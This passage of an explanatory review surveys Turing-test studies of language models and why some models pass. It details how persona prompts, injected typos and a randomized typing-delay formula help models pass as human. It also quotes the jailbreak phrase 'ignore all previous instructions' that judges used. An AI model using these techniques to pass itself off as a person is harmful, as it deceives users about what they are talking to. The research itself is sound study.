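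### Why the results differ

*A Rigorous Turing Test* suggests that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that models passed. Its own data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. However, judges made only one mistake in 37 machine games, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of time on those games. With no time limit, judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify GPT-4-Turbo, and half of them took 12 minutes or less. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment therefore gave judges about as much time as most of the New Zealand judges chose to take, and two models still passed.

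Differences between the models and their prompts are a more likely cause. In the same five-minute games, Jones and Bergen's judges detected GPT-4o without a persona 78% of the time and GPT-4.5 with a persona only 27% of the time. In New Zealand, GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to pose as a student and make grammatical errors, but also to use "formal language" and to wait before answering. A program that only produces text cannot wait unless other software adds the delay.

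The judges and human witnesses probably affect the results too. GPT-4-Turbo did significantly worse in New Zealand than GPT-4o did in the PNAS experiments, even though neither had the casual persona that worked for GPT-4.5. The New Zealand judges had trained for the task and played one game under supervision, while Jones and Bergen's judges played several games online. In the Turing Game, the humans could also cooperate openly against the machine.

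None of these experiments tested the same model with the same prompt under both sets of conditions, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to each cause. *A Rigorous Turing Test* suggests that GPT-4-Turbo's failure may generalize to other language models because recent progress has been incremental. The PNAS results are direct evidence against this generalization, at least for conversations of up to 15 minutes with untrained judges.

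The newer models might still pass under the man–woman benchmark. Judges in New Zealand were wrong in 57% of the man–woman games, while Jones and Bergen's judges were wrong in 73% of games against GPT-4.5 and 59% against GPT-5. But the benchmark comes from only 37 games with different people, and its judges took 24 minutes on average. A fair comparison would need the same group of judges to play both games, with a current model using a casual persona.

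## Do the results hold for other judges, languages and media?

The models passed in English text chats between strangers, and the judges were volunteers, students or online workers with no special training. Researchers have since varied most of these conditions, though often in much smaller experiments.

### Which judges do better

In the 2023 public game, Jones and Bergen found that players who said they knew more about language models were right more often. Age, gender, education and chatbot use made no detectable difference. Players also got better with practice at identifying both humans and machines, so they had not merely learned to answer "AI" more often, which would have made them worse at recognising people.

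Judges did better in later games than in their first. They called the best GPT-4 set-up human about 43% of the time in later games, down from 51% in first games, and called real people human about 68% of the time, up from 63%. The later-game figures are calculated from the published figures for first games and for all games together. In the bell-curve model, d′ roughly doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6. Selection may explain part of the gain, since 47% of players stopped after one game and those who went on may have been better judges from the start.

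In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen found no sign of the link with knowledge, although they had predicted that judges who knew more about language models would do better. Older judges did worse, but the researchers had not predicted that, and testing four traits that have no real effect will produce at least one result this strong by chance about one time in ten.

In the 2026 paper on three-party tests, no trait of the judges predicted their accuracy in both the undergraduate and Prolific groups, and none predicted it in the 15-minute games. Playing more games did not make judges in these experiments more accurate, possibly because they never learned whether they had been right.

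The difference between the two groups was larger. Across all six machines, the undergraduates picked the human in 61% of their games and the Prolific workers in 47%. Jones and Bergen's suggested explanation, shared campus knowledge, only partly fits their data. The undergraduates did better with all but one type of question, and their lead was largest on logic, maths and current events, which have little to do with the campus. They may have paid more attention.

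Shared knowledge may matter more when it is specialised. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Experts, money and training

One objection to all these results is that ordinary people are poor judges. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that models have passed only a very simple version of the test, in which humans do not perform well. Experts, trained judges or judges with money at stake might still identify the machine.

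The evidence on expert, trained and paid judges is indirect. The Loebner Prize used panels of expert judges and never awarded its grand prize, but it ended in 2020, before current models existed. The trained judges in New Zealand and the Mechanical Turk workers who could earn a bonus mostly identified the machine, but they faced weaker models than GPT-4.5. None of these studies tested the same model with both trained and untrained judges, or with both paid and unpaid ones.

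In the five-minute three-party games, judges were most often right when they typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. This technique looks worth teaching, but few judges used it, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway.

A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would identify the best judges in a first phase and test the bots against them in a second. The second phase is essential because some people would do well in the first by luck. If 284 people, the number in the five-minute experiments, each guessed at random in four games, about 18 would get all four right.

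### Reading a conversation instead of having one

Far more people read online conversations than take part in them. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested readers with what they call a displaced Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from the 2023 public game, half with human witnesses and half with machines, and asked each of 109 students to judge a random 50.

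The readers were right 48.6% of the time, while the original judges had been right in 64.8% of the same games. Readers called the best GPT-4 witness human in 78% of cases and real people human in only 58%, which gives a d′ of about −0.57. This means the readers noticed a difference between GPT-4 and people, rather than just guessing, but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The readers were students and the original judges were volunteers from social media, so some of the drop could come from that difference. But the students recognised people and ELIZA about as well as the original judges had and did worse only with language models, which general carelessness would not explain. A reader cannot follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long a reply took, and this probably matters most when the machine imitates people well.

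Readers also did worse with longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suspect this is because judges in the original games could stop early if they spotted a giveaway, which left short, revealing transcripts. Accuracy rose slightly as readers worked through their 50 transcripts, even though nobody told them the answers.

### Software as the judge

The same 500 transcripts defeated the language models of the time. GPT-4 was right in 36.4% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 31.4%, both well below chance. GPT-4 labelled the best GPT-4 witness human 71% of the time and real people human only 35% of the time. In a small trial with 50 transcripts, its accuracy rose to 58% when it could refer back to the earlier transcripts and its own verdicts. (The paper compares this with 58.2% for the student readers, but that figure is their accuracy on human witnesses alone.)

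Newer models are much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute three-party games. For each pair, the software had to pick the conversation with the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable the wording is, picked correctly in 89.4% of pairs. The best general-purpose models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table compares them with the people who judged the original games.

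| Judge | All pairs | Witness without persona | Witness with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |

The persona that fooled people also often fooled the general-purpose models, but their accuracies of 59% and 58% over about 270 such pairs were still significantly better than guessing. GPTZero was equally accurate with and without the persona. It detected ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas Opus and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

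These accuracies are probably higher than a user could expect in practice. GPTZero reached 89% when exactly one of two conversations was known to involve a machine. Its accuracy was 77% when it labelled conversations one at a time, which is what someone with a single suspicious chat would need. The best judges are also newer than the witnesses, so they may have been trained on text those witnesses produced. Even so, the transcripts clearly contain signs of the machine that people miss. Jones and Bergen's claim that a model is indistinguishable from a human therefore applies to people judging without such tools.

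### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English because Finnish is much scarcer in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Earlier research had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people completed their online three-party test in May 2026. Each participant judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. The judge wrote a question, saw answers from a person and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 side by side, and gave a provisional verdict. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's.

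The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 cases and wrong in 16, and the researchers counted three more as undecided because the judge was guessing. The preregistered prediction that judges would beat chance therefore failed. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 provisional verdicts that cited it were right.

The 36 final verdicts alone are weak evidence that the model was indistinguishable from a person. If judges could pick the human 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The 178 provisional verdicts are more informative. They were split almost evenly between right and wrong, and after allowing for sampling error, right verdicts could outnumber wrong ones by at most about 15 percentage points. Judges are therefore unlikely to be much better than chance at identifying the model, at least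 from single answers.

The software gave the model the length of the human's answer, with an instruction to match it. This helped the model because judges could not spot it by its long-windedness, but a real impostor would not have this information.

### Speech

Voice systems clearly failed the Turing test in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people talking with nine systems that answer speech with speech, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dialogues were in English or Chinese and usually lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 listeners then made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine.

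Listeners judged the systems human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system. They judged recordings of two people human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese. Even against the 70% baseline, the best system's d′ is about 1.0, three times GPT-4's in the 2024 text experiment. Listeners could not ask questions, which had helped GPT-4 with the student readers, but they still judged the voice systems human much less often than they did real people.

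The systems' delivery was a bigger problem than their words. Other raters gave them nearly human scores for logic and memory, but low ones for rhythm, stress and emotional tone, and found them too eager to agree and apologise. Li and colleagues also had speech software read out scripts, some of them from real human conversations. Listeners judged these recordings to be human more often than most of the nine systems, but less often than real people.

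Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. This differs from the text experiments, possibly because experience helps only when judges have audible cues. Younger listeners also did better, so age may explain part of the difference between the familiarity groups.

There were too many judgements for chance to explain the failure, but the design may have exaggerated it. Some of the human recordings came from existing collections, so they may have sounded different in ways that listeners could learn. The systems also received only brief role instructions, such as to play the speaker's mother, rather than a persona that researchers had selected through earlier tests. The listening data end in September 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer voice systems.

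### Group chats

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language-model agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many humans were in the room, and afterwards everyone, including the models, had to identify the humans. The people scored 72% and the models 47%.

It is unclear what the 72% measures. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and no machines, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. But they also report that people identified 66% of the humans and that half of those they named as human were machines. These numbers fit better if 72% is the share of individual participants whom people labelled correctly. In that case, someone who called every participant a machine would also have scored 72%. People could still tell humans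 from machines, since they named 66% of the humans but only about 25% of the machines as human.

The experiment is weak evidence either way, because 13 of the 17 people worked in computing and the agents ran on small models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The agents also wrote messages three times as long as people's, which a better prompt might have fixed.

### Imitating one particular person

The Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses friends as judges instead of strangers, so the impersonator has to pass as a specific person the judge knows (the target), not just as a human. The judge chats with the target and the impersonator in one room for up to ten minutes and decides which is the real target. The group discusses a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal quiz questions.

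The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends who competed for cash prizes. Judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which does not differ significantly from guessing.

Next they built a system to imitate Wellyanto, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends, who did not know an AI was involved. When the system competed with a friend imitating him, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with Wellyanto himself, the judges chose Wellyanto in 13 of 20.

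Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the second is compatible with friends picking the real person anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. Wellyanto also had to keep up two chats at once, while each copy of the system had only one. A more basic weakness is that if friends can barely tell each other apart under these rules, as the human rounds suggest, a machine doing about as well doesn't prove much. Adding a crude impersonator, like ELIZA in other tests, would have shown whether friends could detect a bad imitation at all.

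Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related study, the Individual Turing Test, in which people ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. Current methods failed with judges who knew the person but did far better with strangers. This is more direct evidence that common ground protects people from being fooled, although these judges shared years of acquaintance with the person rather than a campus.

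### Where passing is well established

There is strong evidence that a persona-prompted model can pass when it chats in English text for five to fifteen minutes with a stranger who has no training or detection software. This evidence comes from hundreds of games with two populations. It is plausible that models can also pass in Finnish, but this needs a larger test. The evidence that the results hold for judges who read transcripts comes from one study of an old model.

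It is unclear whether the results hold for experts, trained judges or people with serious money at stake. It is also unclear whether they hold for conversations that continue over days, group chats with current models or imitations of someone the judge knows. The only large test in speech suggests that the results do not hold there.

It can also be easier for a machine to pass as human in everyday life than in a Turing test, because people usually aren't looking for a machine. Jones and Bergen argue that their results are therefore probably a lower bound on how often models could deceive people in ordinary life. In the Personal Imitation Game, 14 of the 20 friends said they had not suspected that a player might be an AI, even when the researchers asked them directly.

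## Why do models need a persona to pass?

In the five-minute three-party games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time when prompted to play an introverted 19-year-old, and 36% when prompted only to convince the judge that it was human. LLaMa won 56% with the persona and 38% without it. Judges associate chatbots with long, helpful, polite and well-informed answers. A persona prompt makes the model write instead like someone who types carelessly, doesn't know much and doesn't care about being believed.

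### What the prompts contain

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the PNAS paper, gives the wording of both prompts. The no-persona version has two sentences of its own, which tell the model that it is about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal is to convince the interrogator that it is human. The persona version describes a nerdy, "very chill" teenager who likes video games. Replies should mostly be under five words, with no full stops or apostrophes, occasional slang and some dry humour. The character doesn't know much about the world, doesn't pretend to, and doesn't try very hard to seem human.

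Both prompts then continue with the same long block of practical information, including the rules, recent news, advice to keep most messages under 30 characters and a ban on admitting to being an AI. Because the no-persona models also had this help, the gap between 36% and 73% does not measure its effect.

The table separates the parts of the set-up by the habit that each one suppresses.

| Part | What it adds | Default habit it suppresses | Which models had it |
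|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Age, interests, a subdued personality | Bland, eager-to-please tone | Persona only |
| Effort | No hard attempt to convince | Arguing for its own humanity | Persona only |
| Style | Tiny messages, slang, missing punctuation | Long, polished paragraphs | Persona only, apart from the advice to be brief |
| Knowledge | Little general knowledge | Answering every question well | Persona only, apart from a rule about foreign languages |
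| Background facts | Name, city, local time, news, hit songs, details of the study | Outdated information and no sense of place | Both |
| Timing | A delay before each message | Instant replies | Both |

The character's personality seems to be the most flexible part of the persona. "Dragon", the best prompt in Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, describes someone young and "kind of sassy" who teases or flatters the judge and sometimes swears. The 2025 character is much quieter, but both write very little, punctuate badly, know little and don't appear to be trying. Dragon also tells the model not to overdo the act, banning dated slang such as "innit" and asking for few abbreviations or spelling errors early in the chat.

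A persona with limited knowledge is useful because answers that show too much knowledge can reveal that they came from a model. Maria, the production worker in AI21's game, is bad at maths and refuses to answer factual questions. Jannai and colleagues also describe Henry, a kindly vet in Honolulu who rudely tells people to use Google. Henry's prompt included local weather, headlines and tweets about traffic, so he could talk about his surroundings while refusing everything else.

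This tactic is older than language models. Eugene Goostman, the program that became famous in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Critics said the designers had chosen a young non-native speaker so that judges would forgive bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. Maria's poor English gives judges the same reason to forgive mistakes. But Goostman's persona excused what the program could not do, while the newer personas mostly hide what the model does too well to seem human.

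Models also spell too well. In the Turing Hotel group chats, Di Maio and colleagues found that people made about twice as many spelling errors as the models, although Qwen2.5-14B was closer to the human rate than the other models.

### How the typing delay works

In the 2025 experiments, the delay before each machine message, in seconds, was:

1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × characters in the reply + N(0.03, 0.003) × characters in the previous message + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

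The 1 is a minimum wait. N(0.3, 0.03) is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so typing takes about 0.3 seconds per character, or roughly 40 words a minute. The next term adds about 0.03 seconds per character for reading the judge's message. Γ adds a random pause from a gamma distribution, usually short but occasionally long, to imitate thinking. This pause averages about 0.6 seconds if 0.25 is the scale parameter, as is usual in Python, which the researchers used to build the site.

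A 20-character answer to a 60-character question therefore takes about nine seconds. An answer at the 300-character limit takes more than a minute and a half, almost a third of a five-minute game. Besides looking casual, short messages spare the judge long waits and leave time for more than a few replies.

### Which instructions matter?

In the 2023 game, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending on the prompt. The 6% comes from one win in 18 games, so the true rate could be as high as about 26%. That is still far below the Dragon prompt's 49.7%, so the prompt clearly made a large difference. It is much harder to tell which words were responsible, because the prompts differed in many ways at once. Jones and Bergen also improved the software for delays, locations and timestamps while the game was running, which may explain some of the gap between early and late prompts.

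They also ran two small comparisons in which they kept the prompt almost the same and changed one feature. The first varied how many spelling and grammar errors the prompt asked for. The second varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

| Feature | Base prompt | Pass rates (number of games) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Sardonic, version 2 | None: 20% (90); few: 24% (90) |
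| Errors | TikTok, version 1 | Some: 12% (16); many: 39% (90) |
| Errors | TikTok, version 2 | Few: 35% (57); some: 50% (854) |
| Temperature | Sardonic, version 1 | 0.2: 29% (35); 0.5: 35% (92); 1.0: 31% (446) |
| Temperature | Sardonic, version 2 | 0.7: 23% (146); 1.0: 24% (90) |
| Temperature | TikTok, version 2 | 0.7: 30% (80); 1.0: 50% (854) |

The version with more errors did better in all three pairs, and Jones and Bergen conclude that errors generally helped, but the evidence is weak. In the only pair with equal numbers of games, the gap is four points, which could easily be chance. The two larger gaps would be of borderline significance even in an ordinary experiment. In both, the losing version played far fewer games, and the adaptive selection of witnesses probably lowered its score.

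However, Dragon (TikTok, version 2), a light edit of the "many errors" prompt that calls for less informality and fewer errors, scored 50%, compared with 39% for the earlier prompt. Similar edits to other prompts did not help, and the researchers say small changes often had unexpected effects.

Temperature made little difference with the sardonic prompts. The 20-point gap in the last row is too large to be chance alone, but it may not be due to temperature. Dragon mostly met first-time judges, who were easier to fool. If the lower-temperature version met more experienced judges, that explains part of the gap.

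*AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024) compared personas more deliberately, using GPT to play the highly agreeable Camila, the neutral Emilia and the disagreeable Valentina. Judges took Camila for a human 63.7% of the time, and she got the most votes for most human witness. The paper compares her 63.7% with the 49.7% and 54% from Jones and Bergen's studies, but those studies used different judges, so the comparison isn't evidence that Camila would beat Dragon. Her result does suggest that a curt teenager is only one of several characters that work.

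### With the persona and without it

The three-party experiments give much better evidence, because the software assigned prompts at random, without favouring those that had done well. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Both models gained among undergraduates and among Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen had worried that judges would recognise the teenage persona, since each judge was due to encounter it twice, once with GPT-4.5 and once with LLaMa. They found that judges did not do significantly better the second time.

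Jones and Bergen found that without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, partly because the samples were small. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and ELIZA 23%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it is still a remarkably small advantage over a program from the 1960s.

The human-like prompt in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* asked for sarcasm, typos, changes of mind and personal anecdotes. It helped even a very small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama, in both versions of the test. Each condition had only 29 to 41 games, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

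None of this shows which part of the persona raises the pass rate. Jones and Bergen changed the character, the style, the claimed ignorance and the lack of effort together, and they call for more rigorous research on individual features. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because both prompts asked for short messages, although the persona prompt asked for even shorter ones.

It is also unclear whether newer models still need the persona. GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025. The later 15-minute experiment tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so GPT-5's 59% win rate doesn't show whether it needed one.

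### Can training replace the prompt?

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to train human-like style into models directly. For 557 of the five-minute three-party games, GPT-5 read both conversations, guessed which witness was human and gave reasons. The researchers condensed these reasons into 32 statements about how a person writes and kept the 16 most useful. A simple statistical model weighted each statement by how well it separated human witnesses from machines.

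Brief, casual replies had by far the largest weight (1.37). The next largest positive weights were for typos and loose punctuation (0.71) and lowercase writing (0.47). All three are close to the instructions in the persona prompt. Slang (−0.22) and playful humour (−0.31) had small negative weights, possibly because the persona made the machines in these games use them so much.

The researchers then generated conversations between doctors and patients and trained seven models to prefer those with higher weighted scores. To test one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B, they asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two chatbots posing as patients and say which seemed more human. The trained model scored 62%, the original 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. Based on the ratings, people would prefer the trained version to the original only about 55% of the time.

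Training can therefore make a model's style somewhat more human-like. But both chatbots still had a patient persona, and no real person took part as a witness, so the experiment does not show that training could replace a persona in a Turing test.

On the same scale, where higher means more human-like, the untrained models' average scores were −2.7 for LLaMa-3.1-405B, −3.7 for GPT-5 and −5.4 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored lower than both of its smaller versions. GPT-5 produced these ratings, and they cover medical role-play, but they don't suggest that more capable models write more like people by default.

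### Who deserves the credit?

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that the invented personalities, delays, slang and humour in AI21's game test deception strategies instead of the model's own ability to talk like a person. The same objection applies to the three-party results, because a witness has to work out what the judge thinks a human sounds like, and the persona prompt gives the model an answer. People supplied much of that answer, since Sydney Taylor helped to write the winning prompt, and Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on users of their public site.

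The human witnesses received no persona. They were told to convince the judge that they were human, the same instruction that models got in the no-persona prompt. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. But a human witness already has an age, a home and a way of writing, while a model has to be given these or invent them. A fair test would probably give the model a biography but no advice on how to seem human.

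In the 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen say that whether the model or the prompt's author deserves the credit is "a distinction without a difference". They point out that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from its programmers, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. They add that models are arguably so capable of passing partly because a prompt can change their behaviour so easily.

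The 2026 version drops that phrase. It keeps the first two arguments and adds that a model with no prompt at all would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the no-persona models failed, since their prompt already told them not to admit it. Jones and Bergen now concede that this failure matters, because it suggests that even strong models can't easily infer what will seem human. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen also distinguishes between being able to appear human and being able to work out how.

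They also reject the criticism that the models pass through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary, arguing that a model that wins half its games must seem more human than half of the people it meets. But if judges choose mainly by writing style, a model can beat a real person on style alone, so this argument doesn't rule out such tricks.

The results show that success depended on the model as well as the prompt. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did about equally well. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, and GPT-4.5's larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.5 was evidently better at turning the same description into convincing conversation.

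The *HAL* experiment suggests that the know-how in a persona doesn't have to come from a human author. Software found the rules about brevity and typos by itself, though it learned from transcripts of real people. A direct test would be to give a current model only the rules of the game, let it write its own persona, and see whether judges still pick it over a person.

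## How do humour, emotion and writing style affect the verdict?

Judges spend much of a Turing test on small talk, and they usually base their explanations for their verdicts on the witness's writing style or personality rather than its knowledge. These explanations don't reliably show what separates people from machines. A judge can ask a revealing question but misread the answer, or decide that a model is human because of a typo it was instructed to make in its persona prompt.

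### What judges ask and how they explain their verdicts

Jones and Bergen categorized judges' questions and the reasons for their verdicts in their 2023 public game, their 2024 two-party experiment and the five-minute three-party games in their 2026 paper. The small talk category covers daily activities and personal details. The social and emotional category covers opinions, feelings, jokes, taboo subjects and insults meant to provoke a reaction. One game could contain several kinds of question.

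| | Public game (2023) | Two-party experiment (2024) | Three-party games (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
| Games with social or emotional questions | Not in the top three | 25% | 50% |
| Games with knowledge or reasoning questions | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Reasons about writing style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
| Reasons about social or emotional traits | 27% | 24% | 23% or less |
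| Questions that often went with correct verdicts | Other languages, humour, human experiences | Logic and maths, human experiences | Strange messages, "jailbreak" commands |
| Who did the sorting | People | People | GPT-4o |

Part of the rise in small talk and emotional questions could come from the method. Judges in the three-party games held two conversations at once, so they had more chances to ask each kind of question. GPT-4o may also have assigned categories more freely than people did. But knowledge questions did not rise, which suggests that judges really shifted away from them.

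The fall in style reasons, from 43% to 27%, is harder to interpret because Jones and Bergen added a category for conversational dynamics in the 2026 paper, such as whether the conversation flowed and whether the witness dodged questions. This category accounted for 23% of reasons, some of which would previously have counted as style or social traits.

Sorting reasons is also quite subjective. When two people independently labelled the same 100 games in 2024, about two thirds of their labels for questions matched, but only half of their labels for reasons did. In the 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen justify using GPT-4o on the grounds that it agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, which isn't a demanding standard for reasons.

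Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the human quality hardest for machines to imitate. That is plausible, but strangers also normally start conversations with small talk. Many judges had no clear theory of what makes someone seem human, and gave reasons such as "can just tell".

### Which questions went with correct verdicts

In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences, for example by asking what only a human would know, were right in 75% of games, compared with about 60% overall. In the 2026 paper, these questions were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Testing the witness's humour was among the better approaches in 2023, but the later papers do not single it out. In the three-party games, jailbreaks and strange messages worked best.

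Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily answer questions about human experiences because their training data contain so much writing about things like being in love. But the same was presumably true of GPT-4 in 2024, so this doesn't explain why the questions stopped helping interrogators tell models from humans. The change may be partly due to chance. Human experiences were one of six kinds of social or emotional question, and all six together came up in only about 100 games in 2024. If 30 of those games involved human experiences, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 87%.

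AI21's game provides much more data on personal questions. Jannai and colleagues looked at 400,000 conversations about opinions and preferences and 650,000 about personal relationships. In both groups, players identified bots about 60% of the time, the same as in the game as a whole. Each bot had an invented life, so asking about its life didn't expose it. In 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts, players identified 68% of bots, possibly because the bots had too little information about current events.

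These figures don't show that asking a particular question makes a judge more accurate. In 2024, judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, more often than judges who used any other reported approach. But Jones and Bergen point out that judges may make the accusation because they have already worked out the answer. Similarly, a judge may type odd things in response to ELIZA's odd replies, but ELIZA is easy to identify whatever the judge types.

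Differences between groups of judges can also distort comparisons between types of question. In the three-party games, Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects, while the undergraduates, who were better judges overall, asked more logic and maths questions. Combining the two groups therefore overstates how useful logic questions are and understates how useful emotional questions are. To find out which questions help, researchers would need to tell randomly chosen judges what to ask, as Jones and Bergen propose.

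The same caution applies to the reasons judges gave. In the 2026 paper, verdicts were most often correct when judges cited how the witness handled questions, such as always replying with another question, or said that the witness lacked knowledge. Lack of knowledge was therefore still a fairly good sign that a witness was human, even though the persona prompt told models not to seem too knowledgeable.

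### Spelling, politeness and rudeness

The designers of AI21's game told some bots to make spelling mistakes, which some players thought only people make. In 26,000 conversations with a comment about spelling, players identified bots 54.7% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players noticed a mistake and took it as proof that their partner was human.

Jones and Bergen's judges also drew the wrong conclusions from style. In 2023, they often cited an informal tone when they mistook a machine for a person, but rarely when they correctly recognised a person. By contrast, they cited a believable life story for people but not for machines.

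Judges also disagreed about what a machine sounds like. In 2023, they accused witnesses of being too formal and too informal, too wordy and too brief, and of having grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. Jones and Bergen conclude that no single style will convince everyone. In 2024, the main reasons judges gave for calling a witness a machine were a forced persona, excessive informality and a lack of personality. They gave these reasons for real people as well as for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

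Some judges chose ELIZA over a real person because it seemed rude or sarcastic and they believed that AI is always polite. But in one game, rudeness counted against the real person. The judge picked ELIZA and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

In AI21's game, rudeness was overall a useful sign that a partner was human. Players recognised 86.7% of people who used rude or vulgar language as human, compared with 73% of all people and only 69.2% of overly polite people. Vulgar bots passed as human 47.9% of the time, compared with 40% for all bots, a smaller difference than for people.

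Players' verdicts also varied with how they themselves behaved. The table shows how often several kinds of player called their partners human. The d′ values are calculated from the two percentages using the bell-curve model.

| Kind of player | Called people human | Called bots human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Overly polite | 80.9% | 47.8% | 0.93 |
| Rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 36.4% | 1.06 |
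| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 44.6% | 0.97 |
| Asked for things AI usually refuses to do | 74.8% | 35.1% | 1.05 |

Polite players were readier than others to say "human", so they identified only 52.2% of bots but recognised more people than average. They were not worse judges overall, since their d′ was slightly higher than that of players in general. Players who talked about social media trends were also readier to say "human", perhaps because almost any reply on that subject sounds human.

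Players who were rude or made forbidden requests were somewhat better at telling people from bots (they had a higher d′). This could be because provocation works, or because more experienced players were more likely to try it.

The spelling result is harder to classify because Jannai and colleagues do not report how often players who commented on spelling recognised real people. Those players may have been worse at detecting bots, or more inclined to say "human", as the polite players were.

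### Has anyone varied humour or emotion alone?

No published Turing test of a language model appears to have varied only the model's humour or only how much emotion it expresses. The persona that worked for GPT-4.5 included some dry humour, but it also changed many other things. In the *HAL* analysis, playful humour counted slightly against a witness being human. Judges in 2023 cited humour as a reason to believe a witness was human, but this doesn't show that the witness would have failed without the jokes.

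The closest experiment is *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, which varied how kind, cooperative and trusting GPT-4o was. The researchers gave three characters similar backgrounds as well-off young people from Monterrey, Mexico. They set each character's agreeableness by scoring it from 1 to 5 on nine statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone". Each of 102 students talked to all three characters in random order, for five minutes each. A researcher in another room typed out GPT-4o's replies by hand.

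All three characters passed more than half the time, so the agreeable Camila, at 63.7%, led the others by at most about 13 points. With 102 judges, even a lead that large would be only borderline statistically significant. The study also had no human witnesses, so it is unclear whether the students found the characters convincing or would have called almost anyone human.

The settings also make it unclear what the experiment varied. Camila scored 4 out of 5 on finding fault with others and on being cold, while the "very disagreeable" Valentina scored 1 on both. Unless the published tables contain mistakes, this is the opposite of what their labels suggest. Students in a pilot rated Valentina as much less agreeable than Camila, but one set of ratings put Camila barely above the supposedly neutral Emilia in agreeableness, at 4.12 against 4.

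Kindness and formality are separate traits, so a kind character could do well even though AI21's players associated politeness with bots. A friendly student who uses local slang is very different from a formal, helpful assistant. Neither experiment tested the two traits separately.

A cleaner test would keep the model, persona, message length and spelling the same and change only whether the witness makes jokes. Researchers could test emotional expression the same way. They would need several hundred games per version, because one trait probably has a much smaller effect than a whole persona.

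### Emotional tone in machine and human writing

Researchers can also compare the emotional tone of models' and people's writing without human judges. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The models wrote each reply as a particular user, based on a description of that user's personality and style. The researchers then trained software to distinguish these replies from human ones.

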